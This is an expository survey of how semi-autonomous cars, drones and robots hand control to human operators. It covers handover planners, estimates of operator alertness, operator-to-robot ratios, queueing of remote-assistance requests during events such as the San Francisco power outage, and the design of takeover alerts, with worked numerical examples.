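Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016), in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, turned this into a planner for cars. The state includes who is driving and where the car is, and a state is live if whoever is driving can drive there. A transfer function, ρ, gives the probability that an attempted handover succeeds in a given state, so the planner treats a handover as an action that can fail.

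The probability ρ that the driver takes over when asked can change which route the car should choose. Suppose one road takes 30 minutes but includes a stretch the software can't drive, and another takes 40 minutes and the software can drive all of it. If the handover fails on the short road, the car pulls over and loses 25 minutes. The short road then takes 30 + 25(1 − ρ) minutes on average, so it is faster only if ρ is above 0.6. A rested driver in the afternoon probably meets that threshold, but with a drowsy driver at midnight the car should take the longer road.

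The value of ρ comes from a second, more detailed planner that runs the handover message by message. Its state includes the time remaining, the last message sent and a description of the driver, which it can only estimate from imperfect sensors. At each step it either sends another message or aborts and has the car pull over. Suppose the unmapped stretch is 20 seconds away and pulling over takes 8. The planner then has 12 seconds for messages. If it aborts by then, a driver who never responds delays the passengers but doesn't put them in danger.

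Wray and colleagues assume that the car can always abort safely, which is not true in a tunnel or on a road without a shoulder. They also assume that the human can drive on every road, so the model covers a driver who doesn't take over but not one who takes over and drives badly. They tested the full model on real road maps of ten cities and found that combining car and driver had benefits, but maps contain no information about how drivers respond.

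Zilberstein's definition of a "strong" system relies on a model in which the person eventually acts. That is a fair assumption for a rover whose engineers return to work on Monday, but a car that stops in a live lane to wait for a sleeping driver may satisfy a similar model and still be hit from behind. The label is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which human model the designers used and what it assumes about delay. *When a Robot Reaches Out for Human Help* (Andrés, De Barros and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner for robots that have no plan certain to keep them from getting stuck, and the planner calls a person when they do. The paper uses "dead end" for a place the robot can't leave without help, which is a weaker condition than Zilberstein's.

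### Estimating whether the operator is alert

An operator may also answer every request but fly badly. *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (Costen, Rigter and colleagues, 2022) presents a planner for this case. The planner can't observe the operator's condition, but it can observe the robot's surroundings, which makes the problem easier to solve than if everything were hidden.

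In their example, a drone must take a good photo at each of four points. An alert human pilot gets a good photo with probability 0.9, a tired one with probability 0.3 and the autopilot with probability 0.6. If b is the planner's belief that the human is alert, the human's chance of a good photo is 0.9b + 0.3(1 − b). If only the next photo matters, the human should fly only when b is above 0.5, because that is when this chance is higher than the autopilot's 0.6.

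Suppose b is 0.8. The planner hands over control, and the photo is bad. An alert pilot would take a bad photo 10 per cent of the time and a tired one 70 per cent, so

b = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.08 / 0.22 ≈ 0.36.

The autopilot should now fly. If the photo had been good, the belief that the pilot is alert would have risen to 0.72 / 0.78, or about 0.92. A single result changes the belief a lot because tired and alert pilots perform so differently in this example. If alert and tired pilots took good photos with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, one failure would lower the belief only from 0.8 to about 0.71.

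Flying also tires the pilot. In Costen and colleagues' model, an alert pilot has a fixed chance of becoming tired with each task. If half of all pilots are tired after seven tasks, that chance is about 9 per cent. With that chance, the belief settles at about 0.86 after a long run of good photos. One bad photo then lowers it to about 0.42, so the planner would take control away from a pilot whose earlier photos were all good.

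Such a planner can misjudge an alert pilot who was unlucky, and it may not correct the mistake, because photos taken while the autopilot flies give no information about the human. In Costen and colleagues' example, a tired pilot never recovers, so the belief stays at 0.36 and the human doesn't fly again unless the planner hands back control as a test.

Testing the human can lower the chance of getting a good photo. At a belief of 0.36, the human has a 52 per cent chance of a good photo, compared with 60 per cent for the autopilot. A good result would raise the belief to 0.63 and the human's chance on the following photo to 68 per cent. Leaving tiredness aside, the test is worthwhile only if at least two more photos will follow it. A planner that looks several steps ahead can take this into account, but one that compares only the chances for the next photo never tests anyone.

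The designer could also allow for rest. The framework separately describes how an operator's condition changes while the autopilot flies. If a tired pilot had a 10 per cent chance of recovering during each autopilot photo, the belief that the pilot is alert would rise from 0.36 to about 0.54 after three photos, and the human would get another turn. A third option is to monitor the pilot for tiredness. If the monitor detected tiredness as well as the one in the earlier example detected unavailability, catching 90 per cent of tired pilots and raising false alarms for 5 per cent of alert ones, a reading of "alert" would raise the belief from 0.36 to 0.84 without risking a photo.

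Costen and colleagues compared their belief-based planner with one based on earlier work by Lu Feng and colleagues, which assumes that every pilot tires after the same number of tasks. They averaged petrol use over 2,000 simulated missions. When both planners had the correct figure for how fast pilots tire, the belief-based one used slightly less petrol, with all averages roughly between 520 and 545 units. The difference grew when both were set to seven tasks but the pilot tired sooner. The fixed-schedule planner kept giving control to the tired pilot, while the belief-based one stopped after getting bad photos.

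A second test used the computer game Angry Birds, in which players catapult birds at pigs. One player was the autopilot, and the other stood in for a human who was either skilled or unskilled for the whole game. When the second player had a 25, 50 or 75 per cent chance of being skilled, the planner that kept a belief about that player's skill hit more pigs than one that treated every player as average. When the second player was almost certain to be skilled or almost certain to be unskilled, the two planners did about equally well.

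Neither test involved people. The drone pilot was a set of probabilities, and the Angry Birds "human" was one of two programs. The planner also had an accurate description of each type of operator, which for the game came from 150 recorded games per type. A real fleet would have to estimate these descriptions for operators who learn, get bored and have bad days. The approach also needs frequent results that do little harm when they are bad. The drone's four photo points provide such results, but a motorway takeover doesn't, because the first clear evidence that a driver was too tired might be a crash. In such cases the planner's belief about the operator has to come mostly from sensors and from practice in a simulator.

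### When requests change the operator

Rosenthal and Veloso's planner and the one by Nanavati and colleagues can both predict less help from someone the robot has asked often. Most of the other models so far leave out how a request affects the person's readiness to respond next time. Two earlier models allowed the robot to influence the operator's attention. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy* (2010), by Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues, describes one of them, in which attention rises one level at a time and the operator can take control only at the highest level. The operator can also ignore a request, so a robot that will enter a cluttered area in three steps may need to ask now.

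Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints*, describe a robot arm that puts objects in a box. On its own, the arm succeeds 85 per cent of the time with small objects and 50 per cent with large ones. When a human controls it remotely, those rates rise to 95 and 75 per cent, so help matters more for large objects. The operator can take over only when attentive, and a request makes an inattentive operator attentive with probability 0.85. A sensible plan is to ask while the arm is still moving a small object, so that the operator is probably ready when it reaches a large one. The planner also counts the operator's effort against a plan, so the designer can choose how much attention an extra success is worth. Unlike Costen and colleagues, Fu and Topcu assume the planner can observe the operator's attention.

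*Optimizing Requests for Support in Context-Restricted Autonomy* (Vanhée, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2021) considers robots that may act alone only in some situations and whose support may or may not be available. Its model includes a probability that support is available, but *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) points out that the robot's own requests do not change the operator's engagement in that model. In the new framework, the state also records who has the initiative, how the other party may respond, and whether the work is proceeding normally or recovering from a problem. If the operator's engagement is declining, the robot may wait, ask for confirmation or act alone, and the planner compares these options by their effect on both the task and future engagement.

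Shekhar and colleagues prove that this remains an ordinary Markov decision process, so standard methods can solve it. They have published only a short outline, with the experiments held back for a longer paper, so it is not yet known how much the extra detail improves results. In related work, *When To Seek Help* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) studies when a robot under human supervision should ask for assistance, given how much the supervisor trusts it.

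The best data on how requests affect later help still come from the virtual office study. In its fitted model, a very busy person helps about 7 per cent of the time if the robot has asked at one recent meeting in five, and less than 1 per cent of the time if it has asked at all five. When people were free, the frequency of requests made no significant difference. The study compared different people over a session of about half an hour, whereas an operator may work with the same robots for years. Over that time, asking too seldom could also do harm, because the operator would lose practice and stop expecting requests. To plan for both effects, a designer would need logs of every request and any response over months of real work.

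## Staffing a fleet and sharing one person's attention

An alert and willing operator may still leave one robot's request unanswered while helping another. When one person serves several robots, the chance of a timely answer also depends on the number of robots, how often each one needs help and how long the help takes. Companies want each person to serve many robots, because a delivery robot that needs its own full-time supervisor saves little labour.

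### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, how long it works acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long each spell of attention takes. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, relate these two times to fan-out, the number of robots one person can look after.

Suppose a robot works alone for a time NT and then needs help for a time IT. It takes up the operator for IT out of every NT + IT. An operator who moves from robot to robot without a pause can therefore serve

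fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1.

If a robot works alone for 9.5 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, one person can serve 20 robots, because each ten-minute cycle contains 20 half-minutes. Doubling the neglect time to 19 minutes would raise the fan-out to 39, and so would halving the interaction time to 15 seconds. A clearer screen can therefore raise the fan-out as much as better driving software.

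Twenty is the maximum, and reaching it would require the operator to be busy every second, notice each problem immediately and switch between robots without losing time. Requests for help would also have to come one after another without overlapping.

### Adding waiting time

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time robots spend waiting. A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs attention. With WT for the waiting time per request, the formula becomes

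fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

A one-minute wait per request reduces the 20 robots in the example to 9.5/1.5 + 1, or about 7.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits with 12 people, nine of whom had flown aircraft. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences and had to replan when something unexpected happened. Time lost to problems that the operator hadn't noticed averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queueing. Unnoticed problems made up 63 per cent of waiting time in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out in the harder session by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the interface.

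One interface highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. People who used it focused on perfecting the schedule and overlooked drones that needed attention. Only three people used each interface, so the ranking of the interfaces is uncertain. The finding that unnoticed problems caused the largest share of the waiting is more convincing, because it held in both sessions.

The formula counts every minute a robot waits as the operator's time. That is correct when the operator is idle and unaware of a problem. But when a robot waits in a queue, the operator is helping another robot, so the formula counts the same time twice. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a better estimate for this case. The table assumes that the operator notices every request immediately, and that the time a robot works alone and the time the operator takes to help it vary randomly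 around averages of 9.5 minutes and 30 seconds.

| Robots per person | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 34% | 12 s |
| 15 | 70% | 45 s |
| 20 | 87% | 1.5 min |
| 30 | 99.5% | 5 min |

An average wait of one minute corresponds to about 17 robots if it comes from queueing alone, but the limit is 7 if the robots wait because nobody noticed the problem. A designer who measures only how long robots wait can't tell these cases apart. Better alerts help with unnoticed problems, while shortening a queue requires fewer robots per person or shorter periods of help.

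The table also shows that one operator shouldn't be assigned 20 robots. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did markedly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time, which in the table means more than about 15 robots. Even 15 may be too many if a robot can't safely wait 45 seconds.

The number of robots can also change during a shift, for example when a colleague takes a break. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. In each clip one drone disappeared, and people had to name its colour. People tended to rate their workload higher when the group had just shrunk by two or four drones than when its size had not changed. When it had grown by the same number, they rated their workload the same or lower. This effect on workload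 disappeared with changes of eight or more drones, but people became less accurate after an increase of that size and more accurate after a decrease.

So a supervisor who takes on a colleague's robots should probably get them a few at a time. The evidence for this is thin, because the differences were modest and software can usually report a missing drone by itself.

### One commander and a hundred robots

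The clearest example of a very high ratio of robots to people comes from the US military. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studies the last field exercise of a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, on the Kentucky-Tennessee border. Two trained commanders took turns directing small drones and wheeled robots, which searched buildings and dealt with simulated enemies.

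The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, and chose a tactic such as "surveil this building". Software then picked suitable robots nearby, and each robot planned its own route. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it. Because one command can set dozens of robots moving, the interaction time per robot is a small fraction of the time the command takes.

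Every five seconds, software estimated the commander's workload on a scale from 0 to 100, using sensors that recorded signs such as heart rate, breathing and speech. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. Commanders reached that score in 8 of the 12 measured shifts, but only 377 of the 12,181 estimates (3.1 per cent) were in the overload range. The paper gives 3.2 per cent, apparently from dividing by only the estimates below 60. The longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, and the commanders completed their missions.

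The commander's work came mainly from faults and exceptions, so the number of robots does not explain when overload occurred. A commander with 30 malfunctioning robots can be busier than one with 90 working robots. On 16 November, important visitors watched the first 35 minutes of a shift with 91 physical robots, and 16 per cent of the estimates in that period showed overload. Many robots were blocking one another near the launch area. The commander normally lets the robots sort this out, but with visitors present the commander issued new commands early. After the visitors left, the share fell to 5 per cent. The longest overload came the next day, when the mobile network kept failing. Partway through it, the team restarted the system with only 30 robots, all simulated.

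Adams (2025), in *The Human-Robot Ratio (m:N) Theory*, has since discussed the shortcomings of the traditional view that the number of robots limits what people can manage. The field study supports that criticism, but it doesn't show that one person can look after 100 physical robots without help. On the day of the visit, 74 different physical robots went out in the first 35 minutes, and the total reached 103 only after the team added 30 simulated ones, which cannot get blocked. Other team members changed batteries and restarted the network.

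The sensors also didn't measure how much the commander had to look at. The researchers used an average value from a model instead, so their estimates could miss moments when there was too much to see. The mission could also tolerate a drone dropping out because another could take its place, which is not true of a robotaxi with a passenger inside.

### Ratios in commercial fleets

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per person. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that about half of them work in the Philippines and half in the United States. None of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey's questions about remote assistance disclosed how often its assistants step in. Without that rate, nobody outside Waymo can calculate whether 70 people are enough.

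The Korea Times' *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (2026) reports that one remote operator can now oversee more than 20 of the South Korean food-delivery platform's robots in Seoul's Gangnam district, up from two or three when the service began in February 2025. Over the same period, the number of interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth. That is consistent with the increase in robots per operator, since eight times 2.5 is 20.

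The headline figure of 99.2 per cent refers to distance. The robots cover more than 7,000 kilometres a month, so people are involved in about 56 kilometres. At a walking pace of 5 km/h, that would be about 11 hours of remote driving a month, compared with some 420 hours of service. This suggests that the operator has time to spare, although it leaves out time spent studying the scene while a robot stands still. But the whole fleet has only a little over 20 robots, so no Baemin operator has yet looked after 40.

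The company attributes much of the improvement to operators no longer watching every robot continuously. The system now assigns them a task only when a robot needs help. This removes the long watch during which people's attention declines, but it also means that nobody may notice a failure that the robot doesn't report. A ratio of one to 20 therefore depends on the software detecting its own problems, and the reported interventions include only problems that were detected.

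Serve Robotics operates more than 2,000 pavement delivery robots in US cities including Los Angeles, Miami and Chicago. Its supervisors watch deliveries remotely and step in when a robot meets a complicated obstacle or a safety problem. According to Boursorama's *Serve Robotics lance un modèle d'IA pour des robots plus rapides*, a Reuters report in French, the company's new AI model has cut human interventions by a third and raised speed in crowded places by more than 50 per cent.

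The effect on staffing depends on how Serve counts interventions. If a robot needs a third fewer interventions per hour, its neglect time is about 50 per cent longer, and one supervisor could look after 29 robots instead of the 20 in the earlier example. If it needs a third fewer per kilometre but also drives 50 per cent faster, it needs help as often per hour as before. Each supervisor could then look after no more robots, although each robot would deliver more. Buyers comparing such claims should ask for interventions per robot-hour and the average length of an intervention.

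### The San Francisco outage

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city, and congestion became so bad that police directed traffic by hand at some junctions. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go.

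The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Many sent confirmation requests at about the same time, which created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. As the outage continued, Waymo paused its service in the area, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and says they worked well in smaller outages. It later began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The company explained what caused the backlog, but its size can't be determined because Waymo did not publish the number of requests, the number of assistants on duty or the length of the delays.

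### Why staffing for the average fails

An example with invented request rates can show how such a backlog grows. Suppose that on a normal day each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to handle. The fleet then needs 1,500 minutes of help per hour, which keeps 25 people busy. With 70 on duty, each would be busy about 36 per cent of the time. That staffing looks generous, and the idle time does little harm to safety because the assistants don't have to watch for errors.

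These 70 people must share one queue. If each of them had their own 43 cars, about a third of requests would arrive while that person was busy, even though colleagues were idle, and the average wait would be about 16 seconds. With a shared queue, requests almost never have to wait.

Suppose a power cut affects 1,000 of the cars, each of which needs one minute of help after every ten minutes of driving. Each car takes up an assistant for one minute in every 11, so the 1,000 cars need 1,000/11, or about 91, assistants. There are only 70, who can answer 70 requests a minute, so each car gets help once every 1,000/70, or about 14.3, minutes. In that time it drives for ten minutes, gets help for one and waits for 3.3. At any moment, about 700 cars are driving, 70 are getting help and 230 are waiting.

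The calculation favors the company because it assigns all 70 assistants to the affected city. If the other 2,000 cars keep requesting help at the normal rate and get it first, they occupy about 17 assistants. With only the remaining 53 available, each affected car would wait nearly eight minutes, and more than 400 cars would be stopped at once.

Staffing for the average number of requests fails because requests can share a cause. On a normal day, cars need help independently of one another, so a modest reserve of staff covers the variation, and the number of cars needing help at once would usually be between 15 and 35. A power cut, a snowstorm, a big football match or a faulty software update makes many cars need help at the same time, and the company's averages from quiet days don't predict these surges.

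The queue also grows too quickly for a company to prevent it by asking assistants at home to log in. Once all 70 assistants are busy, the number of waiting cars increases by about 23 a minute at first, and after ten minutes about 145 cars are waiting.

Some cars would have to wait even with 91 assistants. If requests came at random times, the number of cars needing help at once would vary by about nine either side of 91, so requests would outnumber assistants about half the time. With about 109 assistants, that would happen roughly 2 per cent of the time. But on the normal day those 109 people would be busy less than a quarter of the time, and a company may reasonably decide not to pay for that.

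Small changes to the requests for help or the size of the fleet do more than extra staff. If the cars asked for help after every 20 minutes of driving instead of every ten, the number of assistants needed would fall from 91 to 48. Cutting the time each request takes from 60 seconds to 45 would reduce it to 70. So would taking 230 cars off the road, because 70 assistants can just keep up with 770 cars. Waymo's response on the day corresponds to taking cars off the road, and its later software update corresponds to having them ask less often.

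One answer can also serve many cars. If an assistant confirms that a junction is dark and that drivers are taking turns, the next 20 cars to arrive could use that answer for a few minutes. The military commander's tactics worked this way. Sharing answers helps most in an emergency, when many cars face the same problem. But a wrong answer would also reach all 20 cars, and conditions at a junction can change quickly, so the answer should expire soon.

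### Which robot gets help first

When there is a queue, the order matters as well as the number of people. The simplest rule is first come, first served, which gives a robotaxi parked at the kerb the same claim as one stuck in a junction. A standard rule in queueing theory ranks each request by

priority = cost of waiting per minute / expected minutes of help.

Suppose a car in a junction does 10 units of harm for every minute it waits and needs two minutes of help, while a parked car does 1 unit of harm per minute and needs 30 seconds. Dividing harm per minute by minutes of help gives priorities of 5 and 2, so the car in the junction goes first. The parked car then waits two minutes and does 2 units of harm. In the opposite order, the car in the junction would wait 30 seconds and do 5 units.

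Under this rule, a low-priority robot might wait forever on a busy day, so its priority should rise the longer it waits. Help can also come too late to be useful. If a car needs someone to take control within five seconds and every assistant is busy, it should start its fallback immediately, and the assistants should spend their time on cars they can still help.

The formula also treats the robots as independent, which they were not in San Francisco. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants may have to free certain cars first. Before Waymo gave its explanation, he suggested several possible causes, including a loss of mobile communication, cars that rejected the advice they received, and more requests than there was capacity to answer. Waymo's explanation supports the last of these. Smith also warns that a poor system for sorting and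 assigning requests can cause spiralling delays, worse than the staff shortage alone would cause.

The invented outage shows how this could happen. Suppose one answer in four goes to a car that can't move because the car in front is still stuck, and the blocked car has to ask again. The 70 assistants then free only about 52 cars a minute, and the average wait between stretches of driving rises from 3.3 minutes to 7.7. A dispatcher that knows where each car is could avoid this by sending the front car's request to an assistant first. The priority formula should count the delay to the cars behind as part of the front car's delay.

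Software could instead learn the order from the operator. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) recorded which robot people chose to control when they had only a few, and used those choices to model their preferences. With a larger fleet, the model picks the robot that the person would probably have chosen if they could check them all. This improved people's performance in a simulated navigation task with 12 participants. The method saves the time operators spend looking for trouble, which was the largest loss in the drone experiment by Cummings and Mitchell. But it also copies the operator's mistakes, so the choices it learns from should come from experienced people, who helped more than novices in the tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues.

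*Fleet-DAgger* (2022) considers a fleet of robots that learns from its supervisors, so helping a robot both gets it moving and provides training data. The most urgent request may not be the one that provides the most useful data. A company could sensibly answer the most urgent requests first when the queue is long, and use quiet periods to help the robots it can learn the most from.

Planning can sometimes prevent the queue. Zanlongo, Dirksmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Scheduling and Path-Planning for Operator Oversight of Multiple Robots*, consider robots whose routes include critical stretches, such as a narrow gap, where an operator must supervise. Suppose two robots each have a ten-minute route and need supervision from minute four to minute six. If they start together, one operator can't supervise both. If the second robot starts two minutes late, the operator can supervise them in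 turn, and the job takes 12 minutes.

To handle more robots, the planner uses a diagram with one axis per robot, showing how far each has got along its route. Regions where too many robots need an operator at once become obstacles, and the planner looks for a short path around them. Several robots advance together where the path runs diagonally, and one advances while the others wait where it runs parallel to an axis. Finding the best schedule is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast for every large case, so Zanlongo and colleagues search by random sampling and accept a good schedule that may not be the best. They can also reroute a robot to avoid critical stretches while the operator is busy.

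This suits factories, farms and inspection work, where the operator knows in advance which stretches are difficult. It can't plan for unexpected problems, though a robotaxi company could use the same idea to limit how many cars enter an area with a power cut.

None of these rules accounts for changes in the operator's condition. The planner by Costen and colleagues, described earlier, tracks whether one pilot is tired. In a fleet, all the robots would have to share that estimate, because a long, difficult spell with one robot leaves the operator less able to help the next.

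### Dividing the work between two people

In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervise 12 physical robots practising handling tasks. A floor operator watches the robots, triggers takeovers and puts objects back in place after each attempt. A teleoperator stays at a remote-control station with virtual-reality equipment and does the difficult manipulation when a robot needs rescuing. A trained model also predicts from each robot's camera images and movements whether that robot needs a takeover, and the floor operator can overrule the prediction.

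Dividing the work between a teleoperator and a floor operator reduces the time lost when people switch between jobs. The teleoperator, who needs the most training, doesn't have to walk around or reset objects, and the floor operator doesn't have to learn remote control. The floor operator also sees many robots attempt the same task, learns which mistakes recur, and sets up practice on those.

After training on data that the two people helped to collect, the robots reached success rates of 80 to 95 per cent across four tasks and completed work 1.7 to 4.2 times as fast as with their original software. These results show that a ratio of six robots per person can produce useful training, but not that two specialists do better than two people who each do every job for six robots.

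The arrangement also has only one teleoperator, so if two robots need a rescue at the same time, one has to wait, however attentive the floor operator is. A robot arm at a practice table loses a few minutes of work while it waits. A company that copied the arrangement for vehicles would need enough teleoperators for the busiest minutes, and to estimate that number it would have to record when requests arrive as well as how many there are.

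## Designing the request and the handover

An operator who is free to help can still ignore a request, misread the situation or take control at a dangerous moment. How often this happens depends partly on when and how the robot signals a request, what information it shows the operator and how control is transferred.

### When to ask

A robot that asks early gives the operator more time, but more of its requests are needless. Suppose a car at 120 km/h detects what may be a closed lane. At 500 metres the driver would have 15 seconds, but the car is right only 30 per cent of the time. At 250 metres the driver would have 7.5 seconds, and the car is right 90 per cent of the time. If drivers need four seconds to finish the manoeuvre and their response times follow the earlier lognormal illustration, about 0.1 per cent of responders are too late after the early request, compared with 29 per cent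 after the late one.

That comparison assumes that drivers respond to every request. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, the share of alarms that most people responded to was close to the share that were true, a pattern related to the "cry wolf" effect. Drivers who behaved this way would answer 30 per cent of early requests, leaving 70 per cent of real closures without an adequate response. They would answer 90 per cent of late requests, leaving about 36 per cent of closures without one. Missing an alarm in a laboratory does little harm, so real drivers would probably answer more often. In this example, early requests are safer if drivers answer more than about 64 per cent of them.

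A common rule is to ask when the probability of a real problem exceeds c/(c + h), where c is the harm done by a needless request and h is the extra harm done by waiting. If waiting is 50 times as harmful, the robot should ask once the probability exceeds about 2 per cent. But c has to include the harm that follows when needless requests lead the operator to ignore later ones, and a designer who counts only the annoyance will set the threshold too low.

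The robot can also request a takeover in two steps. It first gives an early notice to look up and put the phone down, then a firm request once it has established that the driver must take over. If the notice is needless, the driver looks up but doesn't have to take over. Drivers who can anticipate a request also respond about half a second faster. People may learn to ignore the notices too, so the firm request has to look and sound different.

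### The signal

People respond faster to sound and vibration than to a purely visual request, but vibration works only if the operator is touching the seat, the wheel or a wearable device. Speech can give the reason for the request, but "Roadworks ahead, take over" takes about two seconds to say, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 67 metres. A short tone should therefore come first, then the words, which should also stay on a screen for anyone who missed them.

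Chiou and colleagues used all three channels in their experiments on switching control. When their software changed who was driving, the operator heard an aircraft engine-failure alarm and a synthetic voice naming the new mode, and saw a notice on the screen. They didn't test the signals separately, so it is unclear how much each one helped.

Escalating from a mild signal to a strong one, as Ford's system did, suits early notices. In an emergency, if the person has ten seconds to take over, three stages of three seconds each would use nine of them, so an urgent request should start at full strength.

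### What the operator needs to see

A good request gives the reason, the location of the hazard and what the robot will do if nobody acts. The message "Right lane closed, slowing to 60" tells the driver that the car is already braking, so the driver can use the time to check the mirrors.

Someone who was not watching also needs to see what just happened. The current picture does not show a child who walked behind a parked van four seconds ago. Waymo's assistants can rewind the footage, but a request could also open with a short replay. Ten seconds of video at double speed takes five seconds to watch, which is acceptable for a stationary robot but not for a fast-moving car.

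Drone pilots need context on a larger scale, because they may have to switch from watching a whole fleet to flying one aircraft. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a mixed-reality headset that shows a miniature three-dimensional model of the site, with the drones, their routes and the areas they have already scanned. A pilot can let a drone fly itself, give it new waypoints or fly it by hand through its camera. The other drones continue on their own, and hold position or return to base if necessary. The displays consistently mark which drone is under manual control.

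In an early version, selecting a drone made the model centre, rotate and zoom automatically. This got pilots to the drone faster, but they reported losing their sense of the wider mission. A later version used a gentler zoom instead.

Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, then supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting five buildings. During each seven-minute session, the researchers froze the simulation three times, hid the display and asked the pilots about the mission and the drones.

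| Drones | Awareness of the mission (0 to 1) | Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | Workload (1 to 10) | Points inspected per drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 4.2 | 39.6 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 5.8 | 38.2 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 6.3 | 32.1 |

Pilots still understood the mission fairly well as the fleet grew, but between 5 and 10 drones they lost much of their knowledge of individual aircraft, which they need for a takeover. With 15 drones, several stopped trying to improve the routes and mainly dealt with alerts. In a fleet of that size, the request has to include the information the pilot no longer has. One pilot suggested having the system report only complex faults that need a person. Xu and colleagues recommend listing combined problems first, such as a low battery and a lost GPS signal.

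Output per drone may have been lower in the largest fleet partly because there was too little work left, since 15 drones covered about 480 of the 532 inspection points. The study also didn't compare the headset with ordinary screens, so it doesn't show that the model improves awareness. It had six pilots, so its estimates of the differences between fleet sizes are rough. One licensed pilot said that five drones would be comfortable in the real world, ten would be pushing it, and 15 was only for a simulator.

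### When to interrupt another task

In 2008, Shamsi Iqbal and Brian Bailey found that people were less frustrated by computer notifications, and reacted to them faster, when the notifications came at natural breaks in their work instead of immediately. A delivery robot on an empty pavement can wait for such a break before asking a person to take over, but a car in a live lane can't.

How disruptive an interruption is also depends on how the operator is controlling the robot. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 people used a simulated robot arm on a lunar rover to pick up rocks and place them on a platform. In some trials they steered the arm throughout with a joystick. In others they looked at a rock, which the system highlighted, and pressed a button to confirm. The arm then picked it up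 by itself. They chose where to put it in the same way. The button prevents the arm from reaching for everything the person happens to look at.

In two-thirds of the trials, spoken alerts came every 8 to 15 seconds. People had to press any button for a routine alert, and the correct one of two buttons for an emergency alert about temperature or oxygen. The table shows how much longer people took per rock with alerts than without them.

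| Target area and alert | Joystick | Gaze and button |
|---|---|---|
| Large, routine | 12% | 2% |
| Large, emergency | 20% | 7% |
| Small, routine | 12% | 1% |
| Small, emergency | 3% | 1% |

Overall, alerts slowed joystick users modestly more than gaze-control users, though the difference almost disappeared with emergency alerts and small targets. People answered the alerts about equally well with both kinds of control. Choosing between two emergency buttons took longer than acknowledging a routine alert; average response time rose from 1.42 to 1.67 seconds with the joystick and from 1.42 to 1.54 with gaze control. These results support holding back minor questions while the operator is steering by hand, and asking for one simple action when the answer is urgent.

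### Who starts the switch

A system can let only the operator switch control, only the software, or either one. Chiou and colleagues compared these arrangements using the kind of controller that Petousakis and colleagues extended with a webcam. In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot around an arena, with sensor noise and a shape-matching task like those in the webcam study.

In the second, 12 people drove a real robot around part of a university building in Birmingham, searching offices for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that represented casualties. A box that was missing from the robot's map narrowed one doorway, and the Wi-Fi was weak in one office. The table gives averages per run.

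| Who could switch control | Simulated: time | Workload | Switches | Real: time | Workload | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the operator always drove | – | – | – | 366 s | 38.9 | – |
| Operator only | 419 s | 43.6 | 10.4 | 328 s | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| Software only | 392 s | 28.9 | 3.1 | – | – | – |
| Either | 374 s | 33.2 | 13.6 | 350 s | 29.9 | 15.1 |

In the simulation, people did better when the software could switch control. But the same people had done the operator-only runs seven months earlier, so practice may explain some of the improvement. When either the person or the software could switch control, the software started only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches on average.

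With the real robot, letting operators choose when to switch saved 38 seconds compared with driving by joystick throughout. Letting the software switch as well produced no significant gain over either arrangement, and it caused conflicts over control. The software measured progress towards the goal the operator had set, normally the centre of an office. When some operators moved closer to a hazard sign to read it, or struggled through the narrowed doorway, the software classed this as poor driving and switched to autonomous control. The operators, still in the middle of the manoeuvre, took control back.

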